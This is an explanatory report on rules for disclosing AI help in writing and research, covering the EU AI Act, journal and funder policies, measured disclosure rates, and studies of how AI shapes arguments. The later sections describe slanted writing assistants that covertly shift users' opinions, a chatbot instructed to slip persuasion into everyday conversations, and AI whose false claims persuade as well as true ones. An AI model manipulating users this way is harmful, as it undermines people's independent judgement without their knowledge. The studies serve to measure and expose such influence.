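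The guidelines do not discuss version A, in which the writer puts the chatbot's argument in her own words. The most natural reading is that no label is necessary, because an AI system did not generate or manipulate the published text. She would therefore not need the responsibility exemption, and no label would be required even if she checked none of the facts, whereas version B would require one in that case.

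The Act's labelling duty applies to AI-generated or manipulated *text*, and a court would have to stretch that word a long way to include an idea. There is some support for a broader reading, because the Commission gives the prevention of "manipulation at scale" as one purpose of Article 50, and a chatbot might well manipulate at scale by supplying many columnists with their theses. It is harder to say whether the duty applies when a writer keeps the chatbot's headings, or follows its draft sentence by sentence while changing the words. Material that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic for the marking duty, so the headings might count. The guidelines do not specify how much human rewriting turns AI text into human text.

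China and California also base their rules on what an AI system generated. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible or audible labels to several kinds of synthetic content, including text, and hidden labels to the files' metadata. People who post AI-generated content on a platform must declare it, and the measures make no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers large providers' images, video and audio but not text. The providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the output and offer users a visible one. If the writer posted her work on a Chinese platform, she would have to declare version B but not version A. The Californian act would require nothing for either version.

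### Is it enough that someone answers for the text?

The case for exempting reviewed text is that readers need someone to answer for a claim more than they need to know who phrased it. If an article gives the wrong figure for bus journeys, a reader can complain to the paper, and the paper cannot blame the chatbot. Without the exemption, a piece an expert spent a day checking would carry the same notice as one nobody had read. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check the text, because doing so spares them the label. A regulator can investigate a review by asking who carried it out and what they changed.

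A reviewer can confirm every fact in an article and still miss a slanted thesis or choice of evidence. Suppose that seven studies of road charges find that poorer residents gained and five find that they lost. The chatbot cites four of the seven. The reviewer opens all four, sees that the article reports them accurately, and approves it. To discover the problem, the reviewer would have to search for the five studies that the article never mentions, which is much more work than checking facts.

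How much this weakens the exemption depends on the standard of review. The European Commission sets fact-checking as the minimum and also expects reviewers to know the subject, so a transport specialist might well ask why the other studies were left out. But the guidelines do not tell reviewers to look for missing evidence or question the thesis, and a publisher that does only the minimum will probably think it has done enough.

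Human writers also choose their evidence selectively, and editors often miss it. One difference is that readers can find out who a columnist works for and what she has argued before, and allow for it, but they can't do this with a chatbot whose involvement nobody has disclosed. And if the same model offers the same four studies to many writers, each editor sees only one article and can't notice the pattern.

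Under the AI Act, taking responsibility for content does not always remove the duty to disclose. The doctor who checked every dose and answers for her talk must still label her AI double, because her checks do not make the footage a recording of her. A statement about a dose, once she has confirmed it, is equally reliable whoever wrote it. But a one-sided selection of evidence is more like the footage, because it stays one-sided even after someone has verified each item. Abolishing the exemption would not solve this, because it would add a label to version B but not to version A, where the chatbot picked the evidence.

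## What do journals, conferences and funders ask researchers to declare?

Under the AI Act, a publisher can leave the label off AI-written text if someone has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Scientific journals also require authors to check what the AI produced and take responsibility for it, but authors must still declare that they used it. Journals, conferences and funders differ on which uses must be declared. Several newer rules cover hypotheses and reasoning, which the video platforms' rules leave out.

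### Medical journals

Many medical journals base their rules on the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) updated these in January and added a separate section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* recommends that journals require authors to disclose, at submission, any use of AI "in the production of submitted work". Authors should describe this use in the cover letter and, where there is a suitable place, in the paper. The new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, adds that they should name the tool and its purpose. If they fail to disclose their use of AI, the journal may take corrective action and, in some circumstances, treat the omission as misconduct.

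This trigger is broad because it applies even if no AI wording survives in the paper, and it has no exception for grammar correction. It is also vague about when production begins. An author who got her hypothesis from a chatbot and later wrote the paper unaided could read the phrase as requiring disclosure or not. In the new section, ICMJE asks for transparency "at any stage of the editorial process" and gives manuscript preparation, editing and review as examples, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of the manuscript.

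The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, revised its policy in August 2026 and published a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that authors who use AI must disclose the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. The JAMA Network also bars AI from reference lists, opinion pieces, letters, clinical images and replies to reviewers.

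### Nature, Science and Elsevier

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by how far they influence scholarly judgement. Its traffic-light scheme appears in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* and in an August summary, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026). Green uses help with expression or efficiency and add no intellectual content. In amber uses, AI contributes to the reasoning, for instance by suggesting a method or finding patterns in exploratory data. Authors may use AI this way if they oversee and disclose it. Red uses are forbidden and include generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions with AI and "presenting them as human-derived".

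This is an influence trigger, and it applies even if the authors wrote every word themselves. The red rule on hypotheses forbids hiding where they came from, so authors could presumably publish an AI-generated hypothesis if they declared it, although Springer Nature also holds that AI must not determine a paper's conclusions. The boundary between the colours is hard to apply. Comparing methodological options is green and recommending a statistical test is amber, but a chatbot asked to compare two tests will usually recommend one.

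Springer Nature has also tightened its rule on AI-assisted copy editing. In March 2026 its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempted such editing from declaration. The current guidance tells authors to declare it, and asks for tool versions, dates, prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution.

*Science* has moved the other way on prompts. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief banned AI-generated text. That November the *Science* journals lifted the ban but asked authors for the full prompt, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, describes the current rules for each use. Authors must describe in the methods section any AI that generated or analysed data or changed what their code does. They must acknowledge AI that drafted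 or translated text, giving the model's name and version. They need not declare AI used to polish language, search the literature or gather references. Manusights does not list proposing a hypothesis or an argument among the uses, although authors may not present AI-generated content as original research from other sources.

The publisher Elsevier has separate disclosure rules for AI used to prepare a manuscript and AI used in the research. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, authors who use AI on the manuscript must add a statement before the references in which they name the tool, explain why they used it, and accept full responsibility. They don't have to declare spelling and grammar checks, but they do have to declare substantive changes to sentence structure. Authors should report AI used in the research itself in the methods section, and *Updated generative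 AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) includes research design and interpretation in that category.

Elsevier treats identifying research gaps and generating ideas as part of preparing a manuscript and allows authors to use AI for both, so its rule on declaring AI use in manuscript preparation seems to cover a hypothesis suggested by a chatbot. It also requires the finished paper to reflect the authors' "own analysis, interpretation, insights and ideas", but leaves them to decide when an AI suggestion they adopted has become their own.

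Elsevier tells authors to keep a *process log*, a record made during the work, and to show it to editors on request, but does not ask them to print their prompts. The log might hold saved prompts, AI replies and annotated drafts. It could contain the conversation in which a thesis first appeared, which a statement at the end of the paper would normally reduce to a phrase.

### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

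Almost all journals agree that AI cannot be an author. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* examined 100 journals and found that 97 forbid AI authors, while the other three do not address the question. ICMJE's reason is that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. For Elsevier, that responsibility involves approving the final version, agreeing to its submission and ensuring that someone investigates any question about its accuracy.

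If a reader finds that a table in a published paper doesn't add up, the editor writes to the authors. They must find the original data, explain the error and correct or retract the paper, and their careers may suffer if they refuse. An AI agent might well be able to find the error, but a journal can't hold it to a promise or penalise it for breaking one.

This argument establishes who is accountable for a paper but not who had the idea, because it excludes a chatbot from authorship whether the chatbot moved a comma or proposed the hypothesis. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, stated in its policy for 2026 that a person must still be the author, "for accountability", even if an AI produced an entire piece of research. The person named on such a paper might have contributed little beyond vouching for it.

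Readers used to be able to infer more from a paper's author list, because the people responsible for a paper had usually come up with its ideas too. If AI breaks that link, only a declaration can show where the ideas came from. In mathematics, where AI now proves major theorems, the ban on AI authors is in dispute.

### Rules that name ideas

ICLR has published more than one version of its rule. Its 2026 policy required authors to disclose any use of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and gave help with research ideas as an example. The official wording quoted in a forum post, *ICLR 2026*, required authors to describe the model's role in a separate section only if it had played a "significant role in research ideation and/or writing" and "could be regarded as a contributor". The conference could reject a paper without review for hiding significant use. The post describes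 "mass confusion" among authors, which is understandable given the different thresholds.

ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* replaces the general threshold with a list of tasks. Authors must disclose using AI to propose or refine hypotheses, help develop a theory or conceptual framework, give feedback on the method or interpret results. ICLR only recommends disclosure when they use AI to draft parts of the paper, improve its readability or suggest its structure. The policy is therefore stricter about AI's help with reasoning than with writing, the reverse of Amazon's rule for books.

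Some of the list's boundaries are awkward. It requires authors to disclose using AI to propose a hypothesis, but only recommends disclosure for brainstorming and finding a research topic. If a chatbot asked to brainstorm about road charges replies that they increase cycling most in poorer districts, the author could call that a topic or a hypothesis. The list also requires authors to declare that AI translated their own draft, but not that a chatbot wrote the draft.

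ICLR's sample statement, unlike Elsevier's, includes a sentence listing the required tasks for which the authors did *not* use AI. This is useful because an author who wants to hide that a chatbot came up with her hypothesis has to write something false if she uses the sample, though authors don't have to follow it exactly. If a journal asks only for positive declarations, she can leave the chatbot out.

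Other computing rules are narrower. In 2025, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, asked authors to describe their use of language models if it was an important part of their method. The Association for Computing Machinery requires authors to fully disclose AI used to create content such as text, tables, code or data, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). Either rule would be hard to apply to a thesis that AI suggested and the author restated.

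The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, in effect bans some grant applications based on the origin of their ideas. It will not review applications due from 25 September 2025 that AI substantially developed, or that contain sections AI substantially developed, because it does not consider them the "original ideas of applicants" (NIH, 2025). According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the agency had noticed some researchers submitting unusually large numbers of applications, perhaps with AI, and it also limited each lead researcher to six a year. If NIH detects the AI use after awarding a grant, it may disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

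NIH (2026) repeated the rule in May and also advised researchers to describe clearly how they used AI in developing an application, doing the research and analysing the data. The federal Office of Research Integrity is preparing further guidance.

NIH's rule concerns ideas, but the evidence for a breach will usually be text. A scientist may spend years on an idea and then have a chatbot write the application. NIH would treat the idea as not hers, although the chatbot only phrased it. Another might rewrite a chatbot's research plan in her own words and leave nothing for NIH to detect. In its notice, NIH does not define "substantially" or explain whether AI can "develop" an application without writing any of it. The University of California, San Francisco avoids that last question in its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* by having each lead investigator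 certify that the application is "my own original ideas" and, separately, that AI did not substantially develop it.

### How many researchers disclose

In January 2025, He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals across all academic fields for *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025). Of these journals, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy on it, 27 prohibited it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

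More recent counts are higher but still low. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found statements of AI use in 1.1% of those published in 2024 and 3.7% of those published in 2025. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found such statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical papers, or 2.5%.

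These studies looked for statements in published papers, but two medical journal groups asked every submitting author whether they had used AI. The JAMA Network began asking in 2023, and Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues set out to measure the replies at its 13 journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. Their later research letter covered more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted up to October 2025, of which 3.3% declared AI use. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts at 49 journals. Asking directly didn't produce much higher rates, although some of these manuscripts date from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used AI.

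The engineering count suggests that the form of the request matters. Disclosures there were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration with a standard title and wording. The 3.7% may therefore reflect how many authors received a clear request as much as how many used AI. He and Bu found that two-thirds of their 76 disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had one, so the figure doesn't suggest that the policies increased disclosure.

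### How much use goes undisclosed

Nobody can observe undisclosed use directly, so He and Bu estimated it from vocabulary. They treated each month's published abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing. If the AI share is α, an adjective's expected frequency is (1 − α) times its frequency in human text plus α times its frequency in AI text. They counted the adjectives in each month's abstracts and chose the α that made those counts most likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "intricate" occurs once per thousand human abstracts and eleven times per thousand AI abstracts. If it occurs three times per thousand in the published abstracts, the estimate for α is 20%. Using many adjectives keeps a change in the popularity of one from distorting the result.

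He and Bu analyzed 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. In the first quarter of 2025, the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of roughly 17%. They conclude that only one in every 40 papers with signs of AI included a disclosure.

That ratio doesn't show that there were 39 broken rules for every honest author. The method gives a share for a whole group, which is not quite a count of papers, and it can't distinguish papers a chatbot wrote from those it polished, which many journals exempt. He and Bu also note that formulaic or non-native English may be mistaken for AI text. They didn't know when journals introduced their policies, so some rules may have been too new to affect the papers they studied.

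Even so, the gap is too wide for exemptions to explain easily. The word-frequency estimate includes light uses, but it also misses AI text that authors have rewritten. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with earlier studies that put AI use at 28% to 76%. That comparison is weaker because some of those surveys asked researchers whether they used AI in their work at all, and those who do may not have used it on the manuscript in question.

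Researchers disagree about why authors don't disclose AI use. He and Bu cite unclear rules and fear of reviewers' reactions, and call the silence a cautious approach. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects that description in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*: "I would describe it as a lie." But Glynn also blames publishers for exempting "light editing", a category with no clear boundary. Both views can be right about different authors. A researcher whose chatbot rewrote a few paragraphs may honestly think the exemption covers her, but one whose chatbot wrote the discussion section can hardly think so.

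*AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared AI disclosures in economics working papers with the output of a detector trained to recognise AI-like economics prose. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the papers it flagged disclosed any. Most of the disclosures concerned data or code rather than writing. An economist who wrote her own prose and used AI to clean a dataset would disclose that use without triggering the detector, so the two measures partly cover different people.

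The computer scientists in the *Expectations and Practices* study thought it more important to disclose AI use in research design and analysis than in writing. Yet actual disclosures did not follow that order, and often concerned editing text and code. None of these studies estimates how many papers took a hypothesis from a chatbot without disclosing it. He and Bu's method can't do this because it relies on detecting AI wording.

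### Versions A and B in a research paper

Suppose that the road-charge writer turns her argument into a research paper or a grant application, and that every journal, conference and funder in the table would consider work on traffic.

| Where she submits | Version A: AI's argument, her words | Version B: her argument, AI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Journal that follows ICMJE | Should probably declare it | Must declare it |
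| Springer Nature journal | Must declare it | Must declare it |
| *Science* | No listed duty for the thesis | Must declare it |
| Elsevier journal | Should probably declare it | Must declare it |
| ICLR, newer policy | Must declare it | Disclosure recommended |
| NIH grant application | Ineligible if "developed" covers ideas | Ineligible |

Version A needed no label on the video platforms and probably none under the AI Act, but several of these rules apply to it. They cover the chatbot's choice of evidence less fully. *Science* exempts literature searches, and ICLR only recommends disclosing them. Springer Nature comes closest to covering that choice, since its amber list includes comparing results with existing literature.

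Elsevier's standard declaration has one gap for the tool and another for the reason for using it. A researcher who relied on a chatbot for her argument could fill them with the chatbot's name and "to generate ideas and summarise literature". The declaration would be true and would look routine, but readers would not learn that the chatbot had supplied the thesis and picked the studies.

Some editors would like authors to disclose more. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, an interview study with editors of health education journals, found that most expected authors to name the tool and the task and include a statement of responsibility, but that disclosures often lacked even these. One editor praised an author who had disclosed that AI suggested paraphrases and ideas for structuring the introduction and conclusion. The writer in version A could be as specific by stating that the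 chatbot proposed the thesis, chose the studies and ordered the argument. Springer Nature would still require her to show that the judgement was her own, and NIH could refuse to consider an application that included the same statement.

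## Can AI shape an argument without leaving a mark in the text?

Springer Nature and ICLR expect authors to disclose a hypothesis that came from a chatbot, even if they wrote every word of the paper themselves. This rule is worth having only if AI can change what people argue when they do their own writing. Researchers have looked for this influence in writing assistants that favour one side, chatbots that try to change users' minds, and groups of people who take ideas from the same few models.

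### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Email programs and word processors often suggest how a sentence might continue when the writer pauses. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of suggestions that favor one side. The researchers paid 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

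People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to take its side in their posts. Their opinions also shifted, which suggests they weren't just accepting suggestions because it was easier than writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A shift of 0.2 would move someone in the middle of the group past about 8% of the others.

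Most participants did not notice the slant. Ten percent thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their own view, and 30% did when it disagreed. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong to see how much influence was possible, so an ordinary assistant probably sways people less.

Some of the same researchers have since extended the test to newer models and other subjects. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which involved 2,582 people and appeared in *Science Advances* in March. In one, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. About 30% of them accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions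 shifted too. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

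Warnings seem to work better against a chatbot that argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read that its training data favoured the opposing party. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a sentence they helped write.

An AI assistant's idea can get into an essay without its original wording. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session on screen as they talked. Writers said they broke off their own train of thought to decide whether they agreed with a suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up on fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong".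 The same writer described reworded suggestions as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal, which still put the assistant's topic into the essay. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything.

Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, so Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The assistant's most frequently suggested topics took up more of the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Essays written with AI also covered a narrower range of topics. If the road-charge writer's assistant keeps completing her sentences with remarks about air pollution, she may type an article about pollution herself and believe that she chose the subject.

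### Remarks in passing and open argument

A company that wanted to steer public opinion could tell its chatbot to slip arguments into everyday conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test how well this would work. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

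Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote. On that measure, the covert chatbot shifted 1% of votes, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

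The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

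This weakens the case for making writers disclose AI help as a defence against hidden persuasion. A chatbot that mentions basic income while helping someone with a household budget will probably do little to change that person's views. Velez and colleagues also point out that a covert instruction has to show up in the chatbot's replies. Outsiders could therefore ask it the same questions repeatedly and notice when the answers become more political, without requiring anything from writers.

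The result is less informative about the road-charge writer, because she raises the subject herself and stays on it. Velez and colleagues ran a side test that comes closer to her situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it either positively or in a balanced way. People who talked to the positive version became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the others, and a gap of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks. It is also close to what Jakesch and colleagues found independently on the same subject with a different tool.

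| What people did | Shift towards the AI's side, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks that raised basic income in passing | 0.03 |
| Discussed social media with a chatbot told to be positive about it | 0.17 |
| Wrote about social media with a slanted assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income | 0.36 |

The subjects and survey questions differ between rows, so the comparison is rough. The pattern still suggests that it matters a great deal whether a person is thinking about the subject when the AI takes a side.

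AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. AI moved people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

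The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limits and about 37 without them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A writer who talks through road charges with a chatbot could therefore come away with a changed opinion and several wrong figures to support it.

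These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a writer may publish an article on the day of the conversation, when the effect is strongest, and readers will still find the argument in it after her own opinion has drifted back.

A chatbot can also influence people without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the AI had no instruction to take a side, about as much as they did under the weaker of two sets of persuasive instructions. People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) had the same AI write every reply but told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less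 and changed their minds more.

### Many writers and a few models

Writers who ask similar chatbots for a thesis could also end up with the same one, even if none of them changes her mind. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that ideas from separate sessions with AI models tend to vary less than ideas from separate people. Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) compared several models on the same creative briefs and found that their proposals resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

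The two papers differ on whether better prompts solve the problem. Deng and colleagues restored some variety in two product-design experiments with prompts that targeted the causes of sameness, such as a model's early ideas limiting its later ones. In the *IDEAFix* tests, careful prompts made individual ideas more novel, but together the ideas stayed within the same narrow range. Both results could hold, since a prompt might make one model's suggestions more varied while suggestions from different models remain more alike than those from a crowd of people. In any case, most writers who want an angle on road charges will ask for one without prompting so carefully.

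*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) explains that getting ideas from AI appeals to the average writer, while the group loses variety. This incentive makes convergence more likely. The paper recommends that people come up with ideas themselves, thinking in their native languages, before they use AI to refine them.

Narrow suggestions matter to readers only if they survive into finished work, and the best evidence that they do comes from research grants. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint of a paper published in August, examines applications to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIH. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) puts the sample at 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 public awards from 2021 to 2025. Proposals with more signs of AI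 involvement were closer in content to recently funded work. At NIH they were also more likely to win funding and led to more papers, though not more of the most highly cited ones. The researchers found no such advantages at the NSF.

AI makes wording more uniform, which could make proposals look alike even if their ideas differ. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. To test whether wording explained the similarity between proposals, the grant researchers had AI rewrite existing abstracts and measured how much their meaning changed. According to The Living Library, it barely changed. This suggests that the scientists were proposing more similar research, not just describing it in similar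 terms.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) complicates that check. In the study, AI revised essays that people had written in 2021. The revisions moved the essays' meaning a long way in a common direction, and the change was significant even when the AI was told to correct only the grammar. Abstracts mostly report plans and methods, so they may leave less room for such changes than argumentative essays do. If so, AI rewriting might account for some of the convergence in opinion writing even though it doesn't in grant applications.

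The grant study also can't show that AI caused the convergence. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) reports that applicants split quickly into a group that relied heavily on AI and a group that showed little sign of it, so the two may well differ in other ways. Scientists in a hurry, or with conventional projects, may be more inclined to use a chatbot, and their proposals might have been less distinctive even without one.

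### What a reader could detect

The evidence that AI influences an argument is strongest for people already working on a subject with a tool that favors one side. Separate teams have found shifts of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an openly persuasive chatbot can have a larger effect. For passing remarks by a covert chatbot, the best estimate is close to zero. Models offer similar ideas, but how much this narrows what people publish is less certain.

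Someone reading a single article could rarely detect any of these. A detector might catch suggestions that the writer accepted word for word. But participants in the 2023 experiment typed 63% of their sentences without help, and about a quarter of those with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions. Bhat and colleagues could see the assistant's effect on the choice of topics only because they had hundreds of essays, a record of every suggestion and a control group that wrote alone. An essay about the harms of social media looks the same to a newspaper reader whether the writer thought of the harms or an assistant suggested them.

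Convergence is also visible only when many items are compared. A funder with thousands of applications could measure it, but the grant researchers relied on signs in the text to tell which proposals involved AI. If a scientist took her project from a chatbot and described it in her own words, they would have counted her as having hardly used AI. If such projects are also less distinctive, the true gap between AI-influenced and independent proposals is wider than they measured.

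Version B assumes that the argument stays the road-charge writer's own when the chatbot writes it up, which isn't guaranteed. If the chatbot changes the argument, AI's influence leaves a mark in the text. In a user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models asked to improve people's social media posts sometimes reversed the opinion, and that on subjects such as gun control the reversals went much more often in one direction. The writer could see the change by comparing the chatbot's text with her draft. Her readers would see only the chatbot's text, but a surface trigger would at least tell them that AI had written it.

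When writers use their own words, readers depend on them to report AI's influence, which the writers may not have noticed. In the 2023 experiment, about 34% of participants whose assistant agreed with them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with only about 20% of those whose assistant disagreed. If a form had asked participants whether AI had shaped their reasoning, many would have sincerely but mistakenly said no. They would have found it much easier to say whether they had used an assistant.

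## Should researchers disclose AI help with ideas and judgement?

Writers who put AI's ideas into their own words are often the only people who can report its influence, so a rule about influence has to rely on questions they can answer. The most developed attempt at such a rule is the draft Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research, which would set a common rule for peer-reviewed articles in every field. Its backers are the International Science Council, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the Global Young Academy and STM, an international association of publishers. The drafting team hopes disclosure will make researchers reflect on how they use AI, and does not want it to become a "policing instrument".

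### The draft global standard

In their current draft, from July 2026, Weaver and colleagues propose that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide what is substantive, authors would ask whether a reviewer or reader in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or to judge whether the published work is reliable and valid.

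Authors should look in particular for decisions that an expert would normally make and that AI influenced or took over. They have to disclose these decisions even if a researcher later validated the result, so the draft has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for reviewed text. Even if the road-charge writer confirms that the four studies exist and that she has reported them accurately, she still has to disclose that the chatbot chose them.

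Authors should also consider whether small uses add up. Suppose the writer picks her own thesis but asks a chatbot thirty minor questions over a month, such as whether shops or commuters should come first, whether a study is too old to cite, and whether disabled drivers need their own paragraph. She could reasonably leave any one of these out of a disclosure. But if together they settled what her article covers, under the draft she should disclose them.

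Using AI for spelling, grammar, polishing and formatting generally needs no disclosure, but authors who are in doubt should disclose. Weaver and colleagues considered a numerical threshold but found no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's outcomes AI had influenced. Authors can at least attempt such figures for text, and one published statement reports that AI proofread and edited 25% of the manuscript. They could not measure a chatbot's contribution to a paper's central argument in the same way.

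The draft sorts AI use into 18 research tasks, starting with idea generation, hypothesis development, and searching and summarising the literature. Three more cover designing the study, the data collection method and the analysis plan. The rest are collecting, creating and cleaning data, writing code, quantitative and qualitative analysis, data visualisation, making images, drafting, translation, and editing or rewriting. The list is only a shared vocabulary, and a listed use needs disclosure only if it also meets the threshold.

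Version A, in which the chatbot supplies the argument and the writer supplies the words, fits several of these headings, because the chatbot generated the idea, searched the literature and probably summarised it. But although the threshold mentions interpretation, the list has no heading for interpreting results or building an argument, so it is unclear where she would report that the chatbot put her points in order. Version B, in which the chatbot writes up her own argument, falls under drafting. She should probably disclose it, because writing whole sentences goes beyond polishing and can change the meaning.

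### What silence means

When a paper does not mention AI, readers cannot tell why. The authors may not have used it, may have used it only in ways they thought minor, may have hidden a substantive use, or may never have considered whether to disclose it. Many respondents to the first consultation therefore suggested that every article should carry a statement, even if it only declares that the authors used no AI that meets the threshold. Authors already make a similar statement when they have no conflicts of interest.

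Weaver and colleagues suggest, as one option, that every paper include an AI declaration, whether or not its authors used AI. They note that this would remove ambiguity and might encourage honesty, but would also single out AI, add to everyone's paperwork and perhaps make permanent a practice that is useful only while norms are changing. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, favour routine declarations because they would make it normal to state whether AI was used.

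Under the proposed wording, however, an author who declares that she used no AI "that meets the threshold" is reporting her own judgement of what is substantive, and she may sincerely get it wrong. ICLR's sample statement is harder to get wrong because it names the tasks done without AI. The draft's 18 headings could serve the same purpose if authors had to answer yes or no to each of the first few.

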